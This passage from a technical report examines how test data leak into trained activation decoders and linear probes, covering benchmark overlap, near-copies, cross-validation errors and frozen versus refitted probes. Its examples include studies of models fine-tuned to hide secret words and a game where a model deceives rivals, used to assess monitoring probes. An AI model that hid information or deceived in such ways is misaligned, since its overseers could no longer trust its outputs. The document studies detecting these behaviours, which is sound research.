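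This control applies fully to linear probes, and the probe's result helps interpret a decoder's failure. If a probe trained on some of the pairs can separate the states in new pairs and the decoder can't, the activations held a usable difference that the decoder missed. If both fail, the activations may have held no such difference.

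## How can evaluation data leak into a trained decoder?

A decoder that passes every control for text inversion can still have an inflated score if information about the test items reached it before the test. This can happen while its base model trains on web text, while the decoder trains on activations, or while researchers choose its settings. A linear probe starts from zero weights, so only some of these routes apply to it.

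### The same items and labels

Evaluation data leaks most directly when the decoder's training set includes the test items and their answers. A target model with fixed weights computes the same activations for the same text, so at test time the decoder may receive activations it has already learned to pair with the right answer.

Suppose the decoder trained on a share s of the test items, and its accuracy is m on those items and a on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

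score = (1 − s)·a + s·m = a + s·(m − a)

so leakage adds s·(m − a) to the honest score. Take a test of 1,000 items, 300 of which were in the decoder's training data. If the decoder is 98% accurate on those 300 and 70% accurate on the other 700, it gets 294 + 490 = 784 right, a score of 78.4%. A probe that has seen none of the items and scores 74% appears to lose by 4.4 points. On new items the probe would win by four.

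An overlap of one item in seven would be enough to make the two scores equal, since 28 points divided by seven is four. If the overlap stayed at 30%, a larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The decoder's expected score would still be 78.4%, but its standard error would fall from about 1.3 points with 1,000 items to about 0.4 with 10,000.

The example assumes that the decoder has memorized nearly all the items it was trained on. A decoder trained on each item only once, among a million others, might memorize much less. If its accuracy on the 300 seen items were 75%, its overall score would be 71.5%, and the probe would still score higher. With a 30% overlap, the decoder outscores the probe only if its accuracy on seen items is above about 83%.

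Fitting a probe on test items raises its test score in the same way, but the researcher has the full list of the probe's training examples and can check it for test items.

### Benchmarks in the activation oracles' training data

This kind of overlap is a practical concern because Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on several public datasets that researchers also use to test probes.

| Dataset | Example from the oracle's training data | Comparison at risk |
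|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | "The city of Paris is in Italy." Is this statement true? (No) | Probes for true and false statements |
| Relations | The same kind of question, about facts linking a subject to an attribute | Factual questions such as those in *LatentQA* |
| SST-2 | "contains no wit, only labored gags" Is this a negative review? (Yes) | Probes for sentiment |
| SNLI | Is "The man is sleeping" consistent with a sentence about a man inspecting a uniform? (No) | Probes for logical consistency |

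The paper reports using 48,000 training examples from each dataset but doesn't state which splits they came from. Until someone identifies the splits from the released code or data, any part of these four datasets could have been in a released oracle's training data.

The oracle may also have seen each Geometry of Truth statement several times in training, which would make memorisation more likely. An online *Tutorial* on fitting probes to the dataset uses 7,600 statements from six of its categories. If the oracle's 48,000 examples came only from those six categories, each statement would have appeared about six times on average. The full collection has other categories, so the real figure may be lower.

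The relations data also affect comparisons between decoders. *LatentQA* took its six factual questions from the same collection, which wasn't in its decoder's training data. An activation oracle tested on those questions could have an advantage over LatentQA's decoder because it had already been trained on some of the facts as true-or-false statements.

Leakage occurs when someone downloads an oracle and compares it with a new probe on one of the oracle's training datasets. It doesn't undermine the classification results that Karvonen and colleagues report, because they tested their oracles on seven other datasets.

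Training data also differ between releases, so a dataset held out from one oracle's training may have been used to train another. On the hosting company FriendliAI's site, the page *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B activation oracle* lists language identification among that later oracle's training tasks, although Karvonen and colleagues had kept that task for testing. Another oracle on the site was trained on ten classification datasets instead of seven.

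### Near-copies

A test item can leak without appearing word for word in the training data. A decoder that has learned that "The city of Amman is in Jordan" is true can probably also judge "Amman is a Jordanian city" correctly. A search for identical strings would not find this overlap.

Templates and shared entities cause the same problem. In Nadaf's experiments, each input appeared in eight templates. Nadaf split the data by input, because a random split of the rows would have put most inputs in both the training and evaluation sets.

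When training and test data share words, a probe can score highly just by remembering those words, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random tags. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes the same weakness in its own part-of-speech test. Its tests on two- and three-word sequences avoid this problem because no test sequence occurs in the training data, although the individual words do.

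Near-copies with opposite labels can lower the decoder's test score rather than raise it. Suppose the training set contains "The city of Amman is in Jordan" and the test set contains "The city of Amman is not in Jordan". If the decoder detects the city and the country but not the "not", it will repeat the label it learned for the first sentence, which is wrong for the second.

Excluding exact matches from the decoder's training is still worthwhile. *LatentQA* kept its test personas out of training, so its decoder couldn't recall them. But some of the 3,359 training personas may have closely resembled test personas, as two scientists from the same field might.

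A held-out task can also be a near-copy of a training task. One dataset that Karvonen and colleagues held out contains questions about whether a historical figure is male, and the training data include a gender dataset with questions such as "Am I reading about a male person here?" A good score on the held-out set is fair evidence that the oracle can read gender from new texts, provided the texts in the two datasets don't overlap. It is weaker evidence that the oracle can handle an unfamiliar kind of question.

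Evaluation data can leak into a probe in the same way, when near-copies fall on both sides of its train/evaluation split. A researcher can group the related items in a dataset of 100 prompts by hand, but finding every example related to those prompts among a decoder's million training examples is much harder.

### The same dataset under another split

Many public datasets come with official training and test sets. If a researcher pools them and draws a new split, the new test set can include items the decoder was trained on. Suppose a decoder was trained on the 8,000 official training items of a 10,000-item dataset. If the researcher draws 2,000 test items at random from the pool, about 1,600 of them will be items from the decoder's training set. With the same accuracies as before, 70% on new items and 98% on seen ones, its expected score is 70 + 0.8 × 28 = 92.4%. Five-fold cross-validation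 on the pooled data gives the same result, because every item is tested once and the decoder was trained on 80% of them.

Using the official test set avoids this, provided the decoder trained only on the official training set. The decoder will still have learned patterns in the dataset, such as its typical sources and phrasing and how its annotators handled borderline cases. A probe fitted to the official training set learns these too, so a comparison within the dataset can be fair. But the decoder still has an advantage if it trained on 48,000 examples and the probe on only 100.

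Both scores may fail to carry over to other data. The probe for malicious requests described earlier missed most of the malicious requests from another collection. An overlap count can't measure how much of a decoder's score depends on familiarity with a dataset, since no individual item has leaked.

### Questions, layers and checkpoints chosen by test score

Test labels can also leak through developers' choices. If developers try ten wordings of a question and report the one with the highest test score, that score is partly due to luck, even though the decoder's weights contain no information about the test.

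The size of this effect depends mainly on how noisy the test is. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' held-out classification sets has 250 items, so an accuracy of 70% on one of them has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will be on average about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.5 points, above their true accuracy. That is about as large as the false lead in the 30% overlap example. Real settings usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

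Karvonen and colleagues made some choices, but not others, using benchmarks that they also report. They compared six learning rates for Gemma-2-9B-IT on four such benchmarks, then used the chosen rate for all the open-weight oracles. The oracle trained on the full mixture was stable across nearly all the rates, so the choice could hardly have inflated its score. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions was much more sensitive, scoring 91% on User Gender with the best rate and 65% with the second best. Some of that gap may be a real difference between the oracles trained at those two rates, and some may be luck.

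For Claude Haiku 3.5, they chose the learning rate using validation data and other evaluations that they don't report. They also used a separate validation set to choose between two question wordings for the secret-keeping tests.

The choice of tokens can matter just as much. On Taboo, the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the full prompt and 21.6% when given those from a single well-chosen token. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the right answers may be unable to choose that token.

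Bauer and colleagues compared layers on AObench and reported their final recipe's score on the same benchmark. The full improvement is too large to be explained by a lucky choice among a few settings. Smaller gains, such as the one from moving from layer 18 to layer 22, could more easily be due to luck.

Evaluation data can leak into probes in the same way, because their developers also choose layers and penalties. But avoiding this leak takes less time with a probe than with a trained decoder. Jalal-Kamali could repeat the choice of penalty inside each training portion because fitting a logistic regression is quick. Training one oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on the newer H200.

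### Unlabelled test texts

Training a decoder on context prediction can expose it to test texts, though not to their labels. Karvonen and colleagues took their training passages from web pages and chatbot conversations, and a test built from similar sources may include some of them. Their decoder would then have been trained to reconstruct those passages from activations, which makes text inversion easier.

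Suppose a decoder answers correctly 90% of the time when it recovers the text and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it recovers half of the new texts, its accuracy is 70%. If familiarity with the texts lets it recover 80% of them, its accuracy rises to 82%, even though it has never seen a label. This form of leakage can't raise the score above what the decoder would achieve by reading the text directly.

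Some supposedly unlabelled text contains the label. A web page with a film review may end with "four stars out of five", and a fact-checking page may put "False" beside the claim. An oracle trained to predict the tokens after the review could learn its rating.

Bauer and colleagues train on chains of thought that the target model wrote, many of them about mathematics. If an evaluator gives the target a problem from the training data, the new chain of thought may differ in almost every sentence but reach the same answer. A check for overlap would therefore have to compare the problems as well as the generated text.

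A linear probe has no self-supervised training, so it can't learn test texts in this way.

### Answers in the base model's pretraining

Pretraining may expose a decoder to a benchmark before the decoder is trained to read activations. SST-2 dates from 2013 and SNLI from 2015, long before any of the oracles' base models, so those models' web training text may include labeled copies of such datasets.

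A decoder can also draw on general facts learned by its base model. In Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), the oracle that revealed censored facts more readily without activations already had those facts from its base model. Using such facts counts as leakage only if the evaluation is supposed to measure what the activations add. It is legitimate if the evaluation measures only how often the decoder gives a true answer.

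Pretraining can help the probe as well, because the target model has usually been trained on the same text. If the target has memorised a benchmark item, its activations may contain the answer, and a linear probe may be able to read it. The decoder can use those activations too, but it can also produce the answer from its own weights, since most oracles are copies of their target and have often memorised the same items.

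There is no good estimate of how much pretraining exposure raises decoder scores. The nearest figure comes from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had memorised well-known data tables word for word. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) cites a finding that accuracy fell by six percentage points when researchers altered such tables so that the models could not recognise them.

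### Evidence from tabular language models

The closest documented parallel to comparing a decoder with a probe is Gorla and Puduppully's study of tabular language models, which read the rows of a table as text and predict a missing column. Their example, Tabula-8B, is a version of Llama 3-8B fine-tuned on about four million tables. Its developers reported that it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than methods such as XGBoost, which, like a probe, are trained from scratch on each dataset. They acknowledged that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in the training data but expected this to have little effect.

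Gorla and Puduppully searched Tabula-8B's training data for the datasets on which the model did best, and found contamination in eight of the top ten. One dataset asks whether a woman is in paid work, given details such as her age and number of children. All 753 rows were in the training data with their answers, and Tabula-8B scored 99.6%. Some column names differed between the two copies, so a search for exact matches of whole rows could have missed the overlap.

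Other cases were less direct. Bitcoin price records appeared in up to four places in the training data, each with the closing price the model had to predict. In another task, the model had to name the weekday of someone's exercise session, given the date. None of the exercise records were in the training data, but 844 records from unrelated tables paired one of the test dates with its weekday, and removing duplicate rows would not have caught them.

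To estimate the effect on scores, Gorla and Puduppully trained another copy of Llama 3-8B on general instructions and 10,000 examples of the answer format. They compared it with Tabula-8B on 26 datasets that required predicting which quarter of the range a number fell in. The table shows each model's lead, in percentage points, over always guessing the most common answer.

| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Comparison model | Difference |
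|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Other data | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |

The last column is based on unrounded figures. Tabula-8B had a large advantage on financial data, where the researchers had found exposed answers, and none elsewhere. This is consistent with memorisation, although Tabula-8B might do better on financial tables for other reasons. The search for exposed answers covered only Tabula-8B's best results, so it doesn't show how common contamination was across the benchmark. The table compares Tabula-8B only with another language model, so it doesn't show whether XGBoost would have won on clean data.

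Leakage does not appear to have reversed the ranking of a trained decoder and a linear probe in any documented case. The argument that it could is based on how decoders learn and on analogies such as Tabula-8B and the civil war studies, where correcting the leakage removed most of the complex models' advantage over logistic regression.

Exposure during training doesn't always raise a decoder's score. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that, in some conditions, oracles trained on a model hiding a particular word ranked that word poorly among their possible outputs. Their training questions never rewarded them for naming it. Training a decoder on test items and their answers does reward it for giving those answers, so this is much more likely to inflate its score.

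## Why do probes fitted afresh in each fold avoid that leak, and what can still go wrong?

Fitting a linear probe takes little computing, so a researcher can train a new one for each cross-validation fold. The new probe has not been trained on anything before the experiment, and the researcher can list every example that shaped its weights. It therefore avoids the main way test labels leak into a trained decoder. Test labels can still leak through careless data preparation, data splitting or tuning, and two studies from 2026 found such errors in their own probing pipelines.

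### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, each with an activation and a label, and has put related prompts, such as rewordings of one another, into groups. With five folds, the researcher works as follows:

1. Assign whole groups to folds, with about 20 prompts in each.
2. Set one fold aside and create a probe with new weights.
3. Use only the other four folds to work out how to rescale each activation entry, choose settings such as the penalty, and fit the weights.
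4. Apply that rescaling and those weights to the held-out fold and record the score.
5. Discard everything from step 3 and return to step 2, until each fold has served once as the test.

Discarding the weights after each round matters because each probe has trained on prompts that later rounds hold out. Starting from an earlier probe's weights would give the new probe information about its own test labels. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty reaches the same solution from any starting point if it runs until it converges, because the fitting problem is convex, but a fit that stops early could keep some of that information.

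The five probes have different weights and biases, so a score of 0.6 from one probe needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another. Researchers can avoid mixing the scales by computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the five values.

### Why the held-out labels can't shape the weights

Let θₖ stand for everything the researcher fits or chooses when fold k is the test: the weights, the bias, the rescaling and the settings. Then

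θₖ = A(D₋ₖ, s)

where A is the fitting procedure, D₋ₖ is the set of examples outside fold k, and s is any random seed. The labels in fold k don't appear on the right-hand side. If the groups are independent, D₋ₖ also contains no copies or relatives of the held-out prompts. The probe can learn only the general relationship between activations and labels, which is what the researcher wants it to learn. In the earlier limit on what an honest decoder can add, the term I(Y; θ | h) is then zero, so the probe's output can contain no more information about a held-out label than the activations do.

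In the earlier coin-toss example, each probe can fit its 80 training labels perfectly and will still be right about 50% of the time on the other 20, because those tosses did not influence its weights. The decoder that memorised 60 of the 100 labels would still score about 80%, because it uses the same parameters in every fold.

This argument has two premises. A must include every step that uses the data, and the groups must really be independent.

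### What the score estimates

Cross-validation scores a way of fitting probes, not one finished probe. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, its expected error is the average error of the procedure over training sets of size

N′ = N − N/K

where N is the number of examples and K is the number of folds. With 100 prompts and five folds, N′ is 80. More training data generally improves accuracy, so cross-validation usually overstates the error that the same procedure would have with all 100 prompts.

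This bias can be small. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) simulated a linear regression with ten inputs and 90 examples. Training on 80 examples gave an average estimated error of 0.859, while models trained on all 90 had an average error of 0.851. The gap was negligible compared with how much the estimate varied between datasets. The bias could be larger for a probe with thousands of inputs and 80 examples, because it may gain more from extra data.

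The estimate is also less informative about a particular model than many users assume. In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on other training sets from the same population, not the error of the model at hand. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because the standard formula treats the results of the folds as independent. The results are correlated because each example is used for both training and testing.

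A decoder's score on the same 100 prompts measures one fixed model, whereas the probe's cross-validation score estimates how well a probe fitted to about 80 labelled prompts will perform. If the researcher then fits a final probe on all 100 prompts, the cross-validation score is only a forecast for that probe, because the final probe itself hasn't been tested.

### Steps that belong inside the training folds

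Selecting features on the whole dataset can produce a high score from pure noise. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the activations have 8,192 independent random entries. With 100 examples, the correlation between an entry and the labels will typically be about 0.1 in either direction, and about 22 entries will exceed 0.3 by luck. A researcher who picks those 22 using all 100 labels and then runs five-fold cross-validation will get a score far above 50%, because even though the probe is fitted afresh for each fold, the researcher used the held-out labels to choose its inputs. Choosing the entries again for each fold, using only the training data, brings the expected score back to 50%.

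Rescaling on all the data is a milder error because it doesn't use the labels, but it still lets the held-out activations influence the probe's inputs, and avoiding it has no downside. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) built detectors of wrong answers that use both rescaling and principal component analysis, which compresses activations into fewer numbers. They fitted both on the training folds alone.

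Choosing settings requires scores, and those scores also have to come from the training folds. Nested cross-validation does this by running a second cross-validation inside the first. When 20 prompts are held out, the researcher divides the other 80 into, say, five inner folds of 16. For each candidate penalty, the researcher fits a probe on 64 prompts, scores it on 16, and averages over the five inner folds. The researcher then refits with the best penalty on all 80 prompts and scores the result once on the 20. The inner folds must keep groups whole too. Different outer folds may end up with different penalties, which is no problem, because the score describes the procedure, including its way of choosing. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different scheme, which estimates the uncertainty of a cross-validation score.)

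Jalal-Kamali used nested cross-validation, rather than test scores, to set the penalty in the study of clarifying questions described earlier. The study had 100 examples and 8,192 inputs, and with so many inputs, the penalty strongly affects what the probe learns.

The layer also needs to be chosen using only the training data. Jalal-Kamali's headline balanced accuracy of 0.87 is the best result among the layers tested, so the choice of layer used the held-out scores. The inflation is probably slight, since every tested layer from 36 to 76 scored between 0.83 and 0.87. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, chose the layer within the training data. They probed every second layer of Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to speak up in a group conversation. Before the model began its reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that read only the text. Picking the best layer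 on the test data could easily have produced a lead that small without any real signal.

### Shuffled labels

A fair procedure can still score above 50% by luck, especially with 100 examples. A label permutation test measures how often. The researcher shuffles the labels, which destroys any real link with the activations, and reruns the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty. Repeating this many times shows what scores the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. The p-value is

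p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

where m is the number of shuffled runs and b is the number that score at least as high as the real one.

With Jalal-Kamali's 200 shuffles per layer, a layer that beats every shuffled run gets p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The comparison matters for weaker results such as layer 0, where the balanced accuracy was 0.63. That looks better than chance, but Jalal-Kamali reports only the layers from 4 onward as beating their shuffled runs.

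Rerunning everything is practical only because a probe takes little compute to fit. If the inner round tried four penalties on five folds, each layer would need 5 × (4 × 5 + 1) = 105 fits, and 20 layers and 201 runs would need 422,100. Repeating this procedure with an activation oracle that takes ten hours to train would be impractical.

Testing many layers also makes a lucky result more likely. Recording every fourth of Llama's 80 layers gives 20 tests, and the simplest correction multiplies each p-value by 20. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.10, so this correction can't establish significance for any single layer. Jalal-Kamali's result doesn't depend on single-layer significance, since the real labels gave better results than the shuffled ones at 16 consecutive tested layers and an intervention on the direction changed the behaviour. In *Decomposition-Induced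 Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) recorded the best result over all 21 layers for each of 2,000 shuffles, then compared the best real result with those. This accounts for the search over layers without a further correction.

A permutation test doesn't detect leakage from related examples on both sides of a split. Suppose a dataset contains exact duplicates, and some pairs are split across folds. With the real labels, the probe can classify a held-out copy correctly by memorizing the copy in its training set. Shuffling gives the two copies in many pairs different labels, so memorizing no longer works and the shuffled scores stay near chance. Compared with those scores, the inflated real score looks highly significant.

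### Related examples on both sides of the split

Yen's study shows the effect such a split can have. Yen trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset that gives each question with two versions of a passage, one that agrees with the known answer and one in which that answer has been replaced with a wrong one of the same type. The probes had to detect from the activations whether the passage conflicted with the known answer. The training data contained 852 activations, stored in pairs.

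Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when Yen split the rows at random and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

The probe scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no task because the two versions of each question have nearly the same activation but opposite labels. If a layer offers little general signal, a probe with thousands of weights can still fit its training rows by memorising them. It then gives a held-out row the label of its near-copy in the training set, which is always the wrong label.

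A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If a random split holds out a fifth of the rows, about four in five of the held-out rows have their partner in the training set. A probe that repeated the partner's label when the partner was in the training set, and guessed otherwise, would be right 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. The observed 24.4% lies between that figure and the 50% expected by chance.

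A researcher who sees such a low score can at least tell that something is wrong. At a layer with a real signal, the same leak could lower a good score to a moderate one that nobody would question. Yen therefore warns against using scores from a leaky split to choose a layer. Keeping questions whole fixed the split, but accuracy still wasn't a reliable guide. Layer 20 averaged 0.88 and layer 28 only 0.82, yet the layer 28 probe worked better on the new data Yen had built it for.

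Related examples with the same label push the score up when they are split between training and test folds. Tong and colleagues tested their detectors on questions about scientists, often several about the same person. The Llama-3.1-8B set had 1,077 questions about 335 people. If a model tends to be consistently right or consistently wrong about a person, a probe trained on some of that person's questions can predict the labels of the others from the person's identity, without detecting the error itself. The team kept all the questions about one person in the same fold, which rules this out.

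Grouping related examples in the same fold doesn't always change the result much. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong intermediate answer inserted, and trained probes to detect the error. All versions of a problem share most of their text, but keeping them in one fold changed AUROC by at most 0.003, from ungrouped values between 0.991 and 0.997.

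That dataset may have avoided Yen's problem for two reasons. The error signal was very strong, so the probe could score well without memorising individual problems, and an AUROC of 0.99 leaves almost no room for a leak to raise the score. The check is also incomplete, because twelve templates produced all 500 problems, about 42 each, so holding out whole problems still leaves others from the same template in training. Goel and colleagues partly address this with a stricter test, in which they trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case. Their account of how they chose the layer for the grouped test is inconsistent. According to the methods section, they chose it within the grouped folds, but according to the note to the results table, they reused the best layer from the ungrouped folds.

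Groups can also be impossible to see from the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on wrong ones. As a control, Zolfaghari tried to tell apart two models whose fine-tuning data differed only at random, and got an AUC suspiciously close to 1. Averaging activations over short or formulaic responses had produced exact and near duplicates, some of which were in both the training and test folds. Zolfaghari then assigned each cluster of duplicates to its own group.

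The duplicates were a real leak, but they don't seem to have caused the high score, because the control still reached an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 with the corrected folds. Zolfaghari concludes that fine-tuning itself leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, whatever the data. A probe can use that trace to identify the model. The earlier probes for hidden words may have done this when responses from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both training and test folds.

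Leakage between folds also tends to help flexible models more than simple ones, because flexible models can memorise more. *Refnd* (2026) illustrates this with biological sequences instead of activations. With a random split, predictions from a small neural network correlated with the true values at 0.664 and those from a linear model at 0.599. Grouping similar sequences shrank the gap from 0.065 to 0.022, and with a stricter separation the linear model did slightly better. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the network trained on the random split still had the higher correlation, 0.498 against 0.448, on test sequences with no close relative in training.

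In a comparison between a linear probe and a fixed decoder, ungrouped folds affect only the probe's score. They can make the probe look better or worse than it is, depending on whether related examples tend to share a label.

### Contamination from outside the folds

Fitting a new probe in each fold prevents leakage through the probe's weights, but not through the target model, which stays the same in every fold. Any label the model memorised in pretraining can still reach the probe through the activations. In the earlier notation, this raises I(Y; h) instead of I(Y; θ | h). The probe's score is still a correct measure of what can be recovered from these activations, but it may overstate what the probe would recover from texts outside the model's pretraining data.

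The problem is harder to notice when a researcher fits a new linear layer in each fold to activations from inside a trained decoder, because the procedure looks like ordinary probing. The full readout includes the decoder's early layers as well as the linear layer, and only the linear layer is new.

In the coin-toss example, suppose the decoder has memorised the labels of 60 of the 100 prompts, and one entry of its internal vector is 1 for a memorised "heads", −1 for a memorised "tails" and 0 for any other prompt. A linear layer fitted on 80 prompts will learn to rely on that entry. On the other 20, it will be right about the roughly 12 whose labels the decoder has memorised and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 80%, the same as the decoder's own. Grouping, nested cross-validation and fresh weights don't prevent this, because the features already contain held-out labels.

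The same reasoning applies to any component trained earlier and reused in every fold. A component trained on the test labels can leak them into the evaluation, while a compression method fitted to the test activations without labels can leak only what it learned from those activations.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare conditions, such as different prompts or versions of a model, by fitting a new probe in each. Even if every score is fair, the comparison can mislead because both the activations and the probe change between conditions. Researchers can instead use a frozen probe, which they fit in one condition and apply unchanged in the others.

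Refitting can hide a direction's failure to transfer to other data. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on short, reconstructed excerpts performed near chance on complete conversations. New probes trained on the complete conversations showed much the same overall pattern as those trained on excerpts, with the decision much easier to read after the model's reasoning than before it. Someone who saw only the refitted results might conclude that one probe would work on both excerpts and complete conversations.

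Refitting can also create a difference that a frozen probe doesn't show. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals.

On the ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so neither the training labels nor cross-validation on those conversations can show which of them the probe has learned to read. Either reading gets every held-out label right. On the rival conversations the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC will be near 1 if it reads the true bit and near 0 if it reads the required answer.

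Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, and compared a probe refitted for each variant with one fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen. In a harder version of the game, Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, and the frozen probe was fitted on the version that stated the bit.

| Test on conversations with rivals | Refitted probe (AUROC) | Frozen probe (AUROC) |
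|---|---|---|
| 14 prompt variants, lowest to highest | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| The variant with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Bit that the model must infer | 1.000 by layer 24 | as low as 0.282 |

The frozen probe found the true bit under every variant of the instructions, whereas the refitted probes alone would have suggested that some instructions made the model stop representing the truth. In the variant with the largest gap between the probes, both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, so an ordinary check would have revealed no problem with either. The result was reversed in the harder game, where the refitted probes could read the bit but the frozen probe, which used the old direction, could not. That comparison is less exact because the two kinds of probe were scored on different subsets of the trials.

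Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe. A refitted probe shows whether some weighted sum can recover the label in the new condition, given new labelled examples. A frozen probe shows whether the old weights still work, the relevant test for a monitor that has to run without new labels.

A frozen probe needs its own test against chance. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probes unchanged to sentences in which a model had either copied a false year from a biography or replaced it with the true one. The best layer reached an AUC of 0.98, and shuffling the labels of these sentences gave the smallest possible p-value. But when Yen scored the same sentences along 1,000 random directions at that layer, the middle 95% of the AUCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. An arbitrary direction can separate two classes well when the dataset is small and the classes differ in many ways, so shuffling the labels was too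 weak a test. After Yen corrected for the number of layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only under two of the three methods used to draw them.

Even a near-perfect cross-validated score may depend on the wording of the examples. Zolfaghari's probes for correct and incorrect fine-tuning reached an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but the frozen direction scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of them. Some of the drop may have another cause, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing setup and may have fine-tuned the models in the paraphrase test with different settings.

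## How should a decoder be separated from the evaluation data and compared with a probe?

Properly separated training and test folds keep the test labels out of a probe's weights. With a trained decoder, the researcher also has to keep the test data separate from any data outside the experiment that was used to train the decoder or make choices about it. A fair comparison also requires giving the probe and the decoder the same activations, counting the labels each one used, and measuring the uncertainty in the difference between their scores.

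### Building a firewall

A firewall is an enforced separation between everything used to train or choose a decoder and everything used to evaluate it. A researcher can build one in seven steps:

1. List all the data behind the decoder, including its base model's training text and any dataset that guided a choice of settings.
2. Define the group, the set of related examples that must stay together.
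3. Exclude every dataset, template and named entity that the training and evaluation data share.
4. Search the remaining evaluation data for near-copies of training examples, and remove the whole group wherever one turns up.
5. Choose the question wording, layer, tokens and checkpoint (the saved version of the decoder) on separate validation groups.
6. Lock the test set by fixing its items, labels and scoring rule before running any readout on it.
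7. Score each readout once and report the result.

The list in step 1 has to cover every decoder in the comparison, because teams hold out different data. Karvonen and colleagues kept seven classification datasets for testing, including AG News, a collection of news articles. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes another decoder, whose corpus includes AG News, SST-2 and the control prompts from *LatentQA*. It pairs each text with questions written by a language model rather than topic labels, but asking for the gist of a news article comes close to asking for its topic. AG News may therefore be a clean test for Karvonen and colleagues' decoder but not for this one.

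The list will usually omit some of the base model's pretraining text, so the safest remedy is to test on texts written after the developer collected the pretraining data.

The right group depends on what could reveal a label. For film reviews it might be the film, and for tests on fine-tuned models it is usually the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) split their data by model in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. After further training on the differences between the activations of Taboo models and those of the original models, their decoder got better at recovering secret words from held-out Taboo models. Splitting by prompt would have left activations from the same models in both the training and evaluation data. However, grouping only prevents leakage through relationships that the researcher has thought of.

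Published work has carried out the exclusion step most thoroughly. *LatentQA* excluded its test personas and factual questions from the decoder's training, and Karvonen and colleagues held out whole datasets, which also removes any advantage from knowing a dataset's style. A held-out dataset can still test a skill the decoder practised in training, as the earlier example about historical figures showed. Excluding every related skill as well would make the test measure performance on an unfamiliar kind of task rather than on new texts.

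A search for near-copies can start with methods that take little compute and move to ones that take more. The researcher converts the texts to lowercase, removes punctuation, and looks for exact matches, then for shared runs of, say, eight words. Next, a language model can convert each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the researcher can read the pairs with the closest vectors to judge whether they are near-copies.

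Even held-out data may need this search. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts to match a given activation. Its test began with 512 activations from held-out web documents, and a contamination filter removed 26 of them, about 5%. In the earlier example, where a decoder was 28 percentage points more accurate on items it had trained on, a 5% overlap would add 1.4 points to its score.

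*LatentQA* removed duplicate controls when building its evaluation set, but it generated the training and evaluation sets by similar procedures, so they probably still share topics and phrasing.

For step 5, Karvonen and colleagues used validation prompts to choose the question wording for their secret-keeping tests. But if the validation and test prompts go to the same fine-tuned models, the chosen wording may still suit those models' particular secrets. In Taboo, a stricter test would choose the wording on ten of the secret words and score it on the other ten.

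Researchers need to choose the layer just as carefully. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compared layers for three oracles and used the trained depth with the highest task accuracy for each. The best depth was 25% of the way through Gemma-2-9B but 75% of the way through Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, so a researcher can't just copy the setting from another model.

The researcher can lock the test set by storing its labels where nobody tuning a readout can access them, and by writing down the planned analysis. If a bug forces a second run, the report should give both results and explain the change. Locking prevents later choices from using the test labels, but it can't undo an overlap that the earlier steps missed. Once the test set is public, it may end up in the next decoder's training data, so the search for overlap has to be repeated for each new decoder.

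### Freezing the decoder or retraining it

A researcher can test an existing decoder on new data, retrain it without the evaluation dataset, or retrain it for every fold. The table's compute estimates use the training times that Karvonen and colleagues report for a single run.

| Design | Evaluation labels in the decoder's training | Cost for Qwen3-8B | Cost for Llama-3.3-70B | What the score estimates |
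|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder, new data | None, if the data are really new | No training | No training | How well this decoder reads new data |
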